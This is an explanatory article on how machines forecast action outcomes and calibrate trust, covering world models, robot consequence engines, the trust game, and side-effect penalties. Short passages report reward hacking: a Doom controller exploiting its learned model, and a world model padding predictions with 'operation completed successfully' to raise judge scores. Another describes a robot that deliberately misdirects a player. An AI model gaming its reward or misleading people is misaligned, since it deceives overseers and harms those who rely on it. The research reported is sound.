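# Can machines foresee the consequences of their actions, and can they build trust with other machines and people?

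## What does it mean for a machine to foresee consequences, or to trust?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. How well it behaves without step-by-step supervision depends largely on two abilities, foresight and trust. Foresight is predicting what an action will do, and judging whether that is acceptable, before taking it. Trust is the willingness to depend on another agent or a person when something is at stake, because of an expectation about how they will act. Economists and psychologists studied trust long before it mattered much for machines, while work on machine foresight developed mainly in robotics and machine learning. The two subjects are connected because an agent that depends on others has to predict what they will do.

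Much recent work concerns language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that can call tools such as a browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to advance the task, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the agent observes the outcome before planning again. Self-driving cars and chess engines run similar loops. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent. "Belief" and "trust" can be read the same way, so a machine's belief is an estimate that it stores or computes and that affects its choices.

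### States, actions and world models

Suppose a company asks an assistant program to tidy a shared file store. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the files, their folders, who may open them, and which other programs read them. An action is anything the assistant can do, such as moving, renaming or deleting a file. The assistant usually sees only part of the state. For example, a folder listing does not show that the payroll program reads one of the unimportant-looking files every Friday.

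A world model is the part of an agent, or a separate model, that predicts what follows if the agent takes a given action in a given state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes the target of this prediction as P(o′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next observation o′ given the present state s and the action a. A world model approximates these probabilities without carrying out the action. Robots have long used physical simulators for this. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model does it by writing out, as text, what a terminal, a web page or a phone would show next. The real state may be too large for a language model's prompt, so the prediction may rest on a selection that leaves out something important, in this case the payroll program.

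A prediction's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. A machine with a one-step horizon can foresee that deleting an unimportant-looking file will leave the folder one file shorter, but it needs a longer horizon to foresee that Friday's payroll run will fail without that file. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) traces learned world models from 2018 systems, which trained on observed transitions to predict future states and rewards, to recent language agents, including one that adapts its horizon as it plans.

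### Predicting an outcome and judging it

A correct prediction does not settle what to do. "Two hundred files will disappear" is good news if they are duplicates and a disaster if they are the only copies. Decision theory keeps the two parts of the problem in separate terms. In the form that Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, takes from the leading AI textbook, the expected utility of an action a is

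EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a, e) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible resulting states s′, e is the available evidence, P is the prediction and U is the judgement, a number for how desirable each result is. Say that deleting a folder has a 95% chance of freeing some space, worth 10, and a 5% chance of destroying records that exist nowhere else, worth −400. The expected utility is 9.5 − 20 = −10.5. Moving the folder to an archive, worth a certain 6, is better, even though deletion would probably have gone well.

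*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two parts can also fail separately in a small language model doing household tasks in a text game. The world model predicted the next observation word for word in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the action, such as opening a cupboard, revealed new objects. A second component, the critic, estimated the chance of eventually completing the task from a given state. Even when it was shown the real next states, which ruled out bad predictions as the cause of its errors, it put only 57% of 195 pairs of actions in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. It did much better when the contrast was stark, correctly ranking 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the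 other in none.

Even this imperfect pair was useful. When the agent chose among four candidate actions by predicting and valuing each result, it succeeded in 66.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the candidates. With true results instead of predicted ones, it succeeded in 70.4%. Judging is hard partly because the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In an example from Gao and colleagues, heating a mug may produce one line of confirmation yet meet a condition the whole task depends on, while opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects.

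### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose that before deleting a folder, the assistant asks a second program, a backup agent, to copy the contents elsewhere, and the backup agent reports success. The assistant is the trustor, the party that relies on another, and the backup agent is the trustee. If the report is false, the deletion is an irreversible action, meaning that nothing available afterwards can undo it.

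In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See identify a 1995 definition of trust by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman as the most widely used. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Lee and See instead define trust as the attitude behind that willingness. Under both definitions, trust differs from reliance, which is the act of depending on the other party. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Reliance can also occur without trust. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives the examples of ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which several language-model agents write programs together and one agent's output becomes the next one's input with little checking of its meaning. The later agent relies on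 the earlier one whether or not it has any estimate of how good the work is.

A trustee's trustworthiness is how reliably it does what the trustor relies on it to do. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, express the relation as T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y), meaning that x's trust in y is x's belief about y's trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated when that belief is accurate. If the backup agent makes a good copy nine times in ten, an expectation of 0.9 is calibrated, even on a day when the copy fails. Trusting too much and trusting too little both cause problems. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and how some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of automation.

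Trust can also be limited to particular tasks. The assistant may have good reason to trust the backup agent to copy files but no reason to trust it to choose which files to delete. Reputation is what others know or say about a party's past conduct, as distinct from one's own experience of it. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) illustrates the difference between trust and reputation with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation."

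### Is trust more than a probability?

Many computer scientists have adopted the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust. As *A Classification of Trust Systems* quotes it, trust is a level of subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action, assessed before one can monitor that action and in a context where it affects one's own actions. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to "probability" and "risk", and economists should drop it.

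Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, accept that inference and deny its premise. On their account trust is a set of beliefs about the trustee, from which a decision to depend may follow. The central beliefs concern competence (the trustee can do the task) and willingness (the trustee intends to do it and will not change course). The trustor must also have a goal that the task serves, and must believe that relying on the trustee is at least better than not relying. They do attach a number to all this, a degree of trust, by multiplying the strengths of the component beliefs:

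degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness,

where willingness is itself the product of intention and persistence, and opportunity covers outside circumstances.

They object that the bare number discards the information a trustor needs to form or change it. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is walking home with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain why those facts matter and the colour of the boy's car does not, or what to do about a low figure. For example, two backup agents might both have every opportunity to do the job. If one has ability 0.95 and willingness 0.6, and the other the reverse, both come out at 0.57. Better software would help the second, which is less able, but the first needs a different incentive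 or a different owner.

Economists reply that the probability can include all of this. Furlong describes a theory in which agents form subjective probabilities about other people's future actions, and those probabilities already capture every belief relevant to the decision. Castelfranchi and Falcone largely agree, since they too say that the trustor decides using a subjective estimate of risk, but they add that two trustees with the same overall probability might still warrant different decisions. A defender of probability can account for much of that as well, because a thief and a bungler who fail equally often cause losses of different sizes.

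The beliefs are therefore useful before the decision, for estimating the probability, and after it, for finding ways to raise that probability, while the decision itself can be based on the number alone. The product formula is the weaker part of the account. It assumes that the component beliefs are independent, yet Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves observe that a capable trustee also creates opportunities. The distinction between ability and willingness has lasted better, and *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) still starts from it to test whether language models can detect trust in a conversation. Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994) had already provided a numerical formalism that programmers could build into artificial agents.

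### The simplest rule for relying on someone

Let p be the probability that the trustee does what the trustor expects. Let G be the gain if so and L the loss if not, both measured against not relying at all. Relying has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when pG > (1 − p)L, and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

rely when p > L / (G + L).

Suppose that the space the assistant frees by deleting the folder is worth 10 and losing the records is worth −40. Then relying on the backup agent's report is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the report is correct, exceeds 40/50 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, relying on it is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average; at p = 0.7, it is worth 7 − 12 = −5.

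The threshold depends only on the stakes, so trust can seem to change while the estimate of the trustee stays the same. Jøsang imagines people at a fire drill who refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on an old rope. In a real fire the same people would use it. The rope is no more reliable, but staying behind is far worse. Jøsang calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend "decision trust".

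Checking is often a third option. At p = 0.9 in the backup example, a perfect check of the copy would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so it is worth making if the check itself involves a smaller loss. Experimenters can observe this checking. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how often one language-model agent uses part of a limited budget to verify another. It also compares each model with a version that carries no memory between games, to separate trust from general caution.

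The rule is close to the one the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1990, and it has a mixed record of describing how people behave. Kaehler and Bolle (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta‐studies*, could not confirm Coleman's rule across earlier experiments, though their own experiment, with a wider range of stakes, supported it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) let participants keep $5 or risk it for $10, which puts the threshold at 50%. When the chance of success was 46%, participants were more willing to risk the money on another person's honesty than on a lottery.

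A machine can follow the rule exactly, but it still needs a value for p, the probability that another person will reciprocate. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg point out that this probability is unknown and can only be roughly estimated. The rule also assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone would add a limit on acceptable damage, above which an agent would refuse to act, whatever the odds. That seems sensible for irreversible actions, especially when p is a guess.

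### Two games

Researchers study trust with two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating though all would gain if all cooperated. Kuipers says that reaching the better outcome requires each player to trust the other to cooperate and to accept being vulnerable. That is necessary, but it is not enough in a single round. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating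 yields 2p on average and defecting yields 1 + 2p, so defecting scores more even when a player is certain the other will cooperate. For cooperation to be the better choice, something must link one player's choice to the other's, such as a future in which they meet again.

In the trust game, the players move in turn. An investor starts with 10 units and may send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. If the investor sends x and gets back y, the investor ends with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 3x − y. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns half of the 30, both end with 15. A trustee who cares only about money and plays once returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. But unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a favourable forecast is enough to justify the first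 move. If the investor can send only all 10 or nothing, and the trustee will return either 15 or nothing, then G = 5 and L = 10, and investing pays when p exceeds two thirds.

Both games include a temptation to betray, and Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that theorists have mistaken this temptation for the essence of trust. Two robots carrying a table upstairs share a goal, but each still depends on the other not to drop it.

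### Trust as a forecast

Whether the danger is betrayal or clumsiness, p is a prediction about an action, and it has a definite place in a world model. When another agent is involved, the probability that the trustor's action a leads to the state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(b | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the actions b that the other agent might take. The second factor is ordinary foresight about files or tables. The first is the forecast on which trust rests. The assistant may predict perfectly what deletion does to a folder with a backup and to one without, and still lose the records because it misjudged the backup agent.

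Predicting what an agent will do differs from predicting what will happen to a file, because the agent may also be predicting what the predictor will do. Centeio Jorge and colleagues consider a car that a person drives by following a program's instructions, with the program taking over when there is danger. To predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, the program has to estimate how much the driver trusts it.

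## How can a machine work out what an action will do before taking it?

Most machines that look ahead run some version of the same loop. Write s for the present state and M for the world model. The machine

1. lists candidate actions a₁, a₂, …, aₖ;
2. predicts the next state for each one, ŝ′ᵢ ~ M(s, aᵢ), where the hat marks a prediction and "~" means "drawn from", since M may allow several possible results;
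3. scores each prediction, vᵢ = V(ŝ′ᵢ);
4. takes the action with the highest score, or vetoes every action that scores below some limit and lets its ordinary controller choose among the rest.

How to obtain V is a separate problem. A predictive guardrail forecasts the outcome of a proposed action and blocks the action or advises against it if the outcome is bad. It can use a cruder V than a system that chooses between actions needs, because it only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones.

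A single draw from M can easily miss a rare disaster. If deleting a folder has a 5% chance of destroying the only copy of some records, one draw will show no loss 19 times in 20, even if M is perfect. The machine needs 59 independent draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

To predict further ahead, the machine feeds its prediction back into the model, ŝ″ ~ M(ŝ′, a′), and repeats this for each further step. The number of possible futures grows very quickly. With 30 actions available at each step, there are 27,000 sequences of three steps and about 590 trillion of ten, so every practical system examines only a few of them. Any error in ŝ′ also carries over into ŝ″.

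*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) traces the idea of an internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. John Holland, who studied complex adaptive systems, wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead without committing itself to an action. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged creatures in a tower by how they "generate and test" behaviour. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures try actions out and repeat the ones that work, but a bad action can kill them before they learn from it. Popperian creatures test actions in an internal model first and discard the bad ones.

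### A simulator inside the robot

The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a Popperian robot by giving it a simulator of itself and its surroundings. They call the system a consequence engine. The simulator contains copies of the robot, its control program, the other robots and the arena. A tracker locates the robot and every other moving object, and the engine sets up the simulator to match. The engine then runs the simulator forward once for each candidate action. An evaluator checks the resulting paths for danger, and a further layer of rules turns the findings into scores.

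The consequence engine runs beside the robot's controller, which would still work without it. *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Winfield, 2014) compares the engine to a governor. It inhibits actions with bad consequences, so its output specifies what the robot should not do.

The simulator's speed limits how much the robot can foresee. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) refreshed the engine twice a second and used Stage, an open-source simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine could therefore simulate about 300 seconds in each half-second cycle. They chose a horizon of 10 seconds, in which the robot could travel at most a metre, so the engine could test about 30 candidate actions per cycle. Looking twice as far ahead would have halved that number.

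In one example of the scoring, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision, which keeps the person out of the hole. A guardrail based only on the robot's own safety would have blocked that move and allowed the robot to stand still while the person fell.

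The experiment used small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, standing in for the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. But H swerved away from nearby obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way. On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its goal in every run.

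The team then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield reports that A saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although there was time to save one. The engine made a new decision every half second without storing the last one, so when the two robots were in nearly equal danger, A would set off towards one, turn towards the other, and arrive too late for both.

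The forecasts in those 14 runs were correct, since both robots were about to reach the hole. The failures came from the last step of the loop, when A chose what to do. A rule that held A to its first decision would probably have prevented many of them, but Winfield and colleagues deliberately added no rule for choosing between the robots because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering convenience. The successes were partly due to luck, since no two runs began in exactly the same way and the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

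### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner gave the engine a harder test in 2018. A robot had to cross a corridor about two metres long while five others moved around in it and bounced off the walls. The simulator had to predict how the others would react to the walls and to one another. The researchers counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 cm. They ran 54 trials with real robots under each of two controllers. One used the consequence engine, and the other drove the robot straight for the far end, swerving only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

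The engine cut the share of time in danger from 25.2% to 2.0%, but the average crossing took longer, 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6, and covered 2.65 metres instead of 1.93. When the researchers repeated the experiment entirely in software, the engine cut danger to 0.3%. In that version, the same simulator ran both the world and the engine's forecasts, so much of the difference between 0.3% and 2.0% is probably due to what roboticists call the reality gap, the mismatch between a simulator and the physical things it represents.

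The experiment also showed that a longer horizon is not always better. Almost any path through a crowded corridor eventually meets some danger, so a robot that looked very far ahead would reject every path and stay where it was. Blum and colleagues let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If the engine predicted that an action would be safe, it lengthened that action's horizon by 50% for the next round. If it predicted danger, it cut the horizon by 20% and immediately simulated the action again. It also ignored robots and destinations outside a limited area around the robot, which reduced the load to about nine simulations per round.

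These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so the robot did not have to work it out from a camera. The simulated robots also ran exactly the same control code as the real ones, whereas a robot predicting a hospital visitor would have no such code to run. Blum and colleagues also point out that their engine simulates the other robots as if they had no engines of their own. Two robots that both had one might keep blocking each other, like pedestrians who repeatedly step aside in the same direction.

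### Models learned from experience

Someone had to build the simulator's copy of the arena and match its sensors and motors to the real ones. A learned world model replaces most of that work with data. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, collected 10,000 runs of a car-racing game in which a program pressed the controls at random, and trained two neural networks on the recordings. The first compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, z. The second learned to estimate

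P(z′ | a, z, h),

the probability of each possible next compressed frame z′, given the action a, the present frame z and a running summary h of what had happened so far. A very small controller, with 867 adjustable numbers, then turned z and h into steering, acceleration and braking.

The controller scored 632 on average with z alone, wobbling and missing sharp corners, and 906 when it also received h, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Because h carried information about what was likely to come next, the controller could use that forecast as an input and react at once, without listing candidate actions or comparing futures.

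Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a controller could earn a high score in the model by exploiting quirks of the neural network, without having learned to play Doom.

The same problem affects any system that picks the action with the best predicted score. If 30 actions are all worth 0 and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action will appear to be worth about 2. As a machine searches an imperfect model more thoroughly, its choice depends more on the model's mistakes.

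The Dreamer series of agents developed the method of training inside a model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented a third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, which it learned to do by playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) obtained diamonds with a fourth version that trained only on recordings, without playing the game. That is closer to what a robot maker would want, since a half-trained robot can be dangerous. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video, only a small part of which needs to include recorded actions. It then learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improves by trial and error inside its own predictions.

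Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, far more than the model can usefully imagine at once. A separate part of the network therefore estimates the rewards beyond the imagined stretch. Each further step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Long imagined videos also tend to drift. Hafner and colleagues reduced this drift by having the network predict each clean frame directly. The more usual target, a correction to a noisy frame, left small errors that built up. The model's memory covers only 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so it has no record of anything that went out of view before that.

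Once trained, Dreamer 4 acts without comparing possible futures, whereas *Tiresias* (2026) uses a learned model to compare them when choosing what to do. One network proposes sequences of movements based on a camera image and a written instruction, and a second shortlists them. A video model then generates what the camera would see along each shortlisted route, and the system chooses a plan using a combined score for the route and the generated images.

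### Predicting the next screen in words

Agents that work in browsers and command lines receive most of their observations as text, so a language model can serve as M. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model by

ô′ ~ p(· | d, h, a),

where ô′ is the predicted next observation, d is a description of the environment, h is the history of actions and observations, and a is the proposed action. An ordinary language model can attempt this with suitable instructions. The prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tells the model that it is a world model for a particular text game. It supplies the task, the history and the action, then asks for step-by-step reasoning about the action's effect, followed by the next observation.

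Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 web agent in which one model predicts the page that each candidate click would lead to and another scores the predictions. The agent then makes the click with the best score. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such predictions make agents safer.

A model that predicts text can miss changes that the text doesn't show, a weakness the robot simulators did not have. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* separates two stages, in which an action first changes the state and the new state then produces an observation. A language world model usually learns from the observations alone. Deleting a file often prints nothing, so a model can predict the empty response perfectly without representing anything the deletion broke. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns more generally that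 a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what each action causes.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, addresses the second problem with more than ten million recorded interactions from seven settings, including terminals, web browsers, Android phones and search engines. To measure prediction quality, the team had a judge model compare predicted responses with 2,170 real ones for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. It did best on software engineering, with 68.5. It scored only 37.8 on web search, though that was the highest score of any model tested. Search results depend on many changing facts that a model can't work out from the query.

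The team also tested whether learning to predict improves an agent's own decisions. They trained a smaller model to predict single responses, then used it as an agent without further training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The accuracy of the predictions in its written reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

In one task the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, and it kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would check the address before consulting the routing rules, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients, and the task succeeded.

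The 78.3% covers only the turns in which the model wrote down an explicit prediction, and the two versions may have done so on different turns. Better foresight probably contributed to the higher success rate, but the training may also have improved the model's reasoning in other ways. Predictions are also less reliable for whole plans than for single steps. If errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be right 48% of the time, and ten in a row about 9%. An agent can avoid most of this accumulation of errors by checking the real result after every action, as the consequence engine does by starting afresh every half second, but not when the first action is irreversible.

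During training, the judge's scores served as rewards, and the world model learned to raise them by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions. This matters for using such models as guardrails, because a model that habitually predicts success would be useless for vetoing actions. The team countered the problem with exact checks that these phrases could not influence.

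### Predicting an experiment's result

Predicting what a program will do can replace hours of running it. AI agents that do machine-learning research write a program, run it, read the output and revise it, and each run may involve training a model. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read such a program and predict what the terminal would show, including error messages, training logs and the final score. The training data came from 497,056 earlier runs, more than half of which had crashed. On 1,700 new programs, the model's prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time. Among much larger models given only instructions, the best was right 41.1% of the time. Copying the output of the most similar program in the records was right only 28.0% of the time, so the model had learned to do more than look up past results.

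The smaller model caught every syntax error, since those are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because running time has to be estimated from the size of the data and the model the program uses. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training records. On three unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for the best of the larger models, so much of its advantage over them came from experience with the original tasks.

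MLE-World also lets the agent run a program for real when confidence in the model's prediction is low. The model first predicts the type of error, if any, and the probability it gives to that answer serves as the measure of confidence. The agent also runs any program that the model predicts will set a new best score, and it never runs one that the model predicts will time out. These rules saved 30–40% of real running time, with little change in the quality of the final programs for most ways of choosing among candidates.

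Forecasts also seemed to help agents find better programs. Without forecasts, the agent's programs averaged the 45th percentile on the competition leaderboards. When the agent used forecasts without the confidence check, the five methods tested for choosing among candidates averaged between the 47th and the 52nd. Only the best method beat the agent without forecasts by more than twice the standard error. It gave a bonus to programs whose results were uncertain, since a trial might show that they were better than forecast.

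Both uses of uncertainty make sense because a failed run wastes only time, but they would be mistakes for an irreversible action. If a machine is unsure what deleting the records will do, it should not delete them to find out, and it should treat its uncertainty as a reason against deleting them.

### What each kind of model needs and misses

| Kind of model | What it needs in advance | How far it looks | What it tends to miss |
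|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in simulator (consequence engine) | A map, calibrated sensors and the other robots' control programs | 7.5–15 seconds in the corridor | Anything nobody programmed in |
| Learned from recordings (Dreamer 4) | Many hours of video from the same kind of world, some of it with actions | Many frames, plus an estimate of later rewards | Situations absent from the recordings, and things long out of view |
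| Language model (Qwen-AgentWorld, MLE-World) | Broad text, logs of actions and responses, and a description of the starting state | Usually one response, which may cover hours of computing | Silent changes, current facts and running times |

The number of steps in a prediction is a poor measure of how far ahead a model predicts. The consequence engine simulates many small movements to cover ten seconds, while MLE-World covers a whole training run in one prediction. For a model to reveal a harm, the harm must fall within the period the model covers and show up in what it predicts.

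In the earlier example, an assistant is about to delete a file that Friday's payroll run needs. A simulator would reveal the failure if it included the payroll program and ran through to Friday, but the person who set it up might not have thought of either. A model trained on the company's records might predict the failure if someone had deleted such a file before and the records linked that deletion to the failed payroll run days later. A language model was probably trained on text about payroll programs failing because of missing files, so it alone might raise the possibility without any preparation. But it cannot establish that this program reads this file unless something in its prompt shows it. The assistant would do better to search the payroll program's settings for the file's name before getting a forecast from any model.

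## How does a machine judge whether a foreseen outcome is acceptable?

Two machines can make the same correct forecast and act on it in opposite ways. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed this with a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the laboratory floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red humanoid robot stood in for a human player, and only its assistant, a blue robot, knew which button was right.

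About once a second the assistant compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It inferred the player's target from the direction of travel, projected both robots' paths, and assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed. It then scored the predicted result for each robot from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ending up further from the wrong button. One line of code determined which score counted:

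| Line of code | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| q = q(player) | Pointed out the right button when the player headed for the wrong one |
| q = q(assistant) | Went to the right button itself, whatever the player did |
| q = −q(player) | Pointed to the wrong button when the player headed for the right one |

All three versions used the same predictor. The third correctly predicted that the player would follow the assistant's advice, and used that prediction to do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield ran only a handful of trials, but these are enough to show how small the change between versions is. They concluded that engineering alone cannot stop people from building harmful robots, and that legislation will be needed.

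### Ranked rules

The robot with the consequence engine followed a ranked rule that put the person's safety before its own. Such a rule is easy to write down and inspect, and no amount of convenience for the robot can outweigh a danger to the person.

But a strict ranking ignores the size of the differences. The same rule would have the robot accept its own certain destruction to lower the person's danger score from 5 to 4. A file assistant whose first rule was never to risk the only copy of a record could never delete anything, because it might always have overlooked something. Requiring a minimum difference in scores before acting helps. Vanderelst and Winfield's assistant intervened only if the scores of its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

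### A small benefit against a rare disaster

Expected value takes the size of an outcome into account. Suppose an assistant can delete an old database, which would free storage worth 10. There is a 1% chance that the database holds the only copy of records worth 5,000.

The assistant could first ask the owner, with a penalty of 1 for the interruption. Suppose the owner recognises nine in ten important databases and never objects to deleting an unimportant one. Alternatively, the assistant could make a backup, with a penalty of 2. The backup works 95% of the time, and restoring it adds a penalty of 20.

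| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database alone | | 0 |
| Delete it | 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 | −40 |
| Ask, then delete if the owner agrees | 0.991 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 − 1 | 3.9 |
| Back it up, then delete | 10 − 2 − 0.01 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5,000) | 5.3 |

Deleting the database immediately would go well 99 times in 100, but it is still by far the worst option. Asking the owner first or making a backup first would each turn the expected loss into an expected gain. Which of the two is better depends on details such as how likely the owner is to know the answer. If the owner always knew, asking would have an expected value of 8.9.

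The backup also makes the decision less sensitive to the forecast. Deleting outright is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, but with a backup the limit is about 3%. An assistant that can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance can still use the second limit, because both are below it. Risk also accumulates with repetition, and an agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

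The calculation depends on the figure of 5,000, which somebody has to supply. Nobody can assign a value in advance to every file in a company, let alone to every way an agent might disturb them.

### Penalties for side effects

One response is to penalise disruption in general, without listing what matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and prevent the omelette. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

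r(s, a) − β × d(s′; z),

where s′ is the state after the action, z is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ falls short of z, and β sets how much that matters. A few seconds saved do not justify breaking the vase, while the large reward for the omelette justifies breaking the eggs.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the action removes:

d(s′; z) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(z; x) − R(s′; x), 0).

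The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(z; x) is the reachability of x from z. In the simplest version, with no randomness, it is 1 if the agent could ever get from z to x and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum with 0 means the penalty counts the options the agent loses but not the ones it gains.

For a small example, imagine a room three squares by three with a box in the middle. A robot can push the box but not pull it. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and once it is in a corner, it is stuck. Counting only the position of the box, and taking the middle as the baseline, the penalties are:

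| Where the box ends up | Positions it can still reach | Penalty for not being able to return | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 3 | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

A penalty based only on whether the box can return to the middle is the same whether the box ends up against the wall or in the corner. Krakovna and colleagues found this failure in a similar grid, where a box blocked the robot's way. The robot could push the box into a corner on the shortest route or push it aside on a slightly longer one. With the simpler penalty, it took the shortest route whichever baseline they used. Relative reachability gave it a reason to take the longer one.

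The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline z is the agent's starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including a person eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If z is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action only with doing nothing at that step. They also project both cases forward to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt. That projection requires a world model, so the quality of the penalty depends on how well the agent can predict outcomes.

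Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so losing the ability to restore a payroll file counts no more than losing the ability to restore a duplicate. A related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of possible goals instead of states and penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue those goals.

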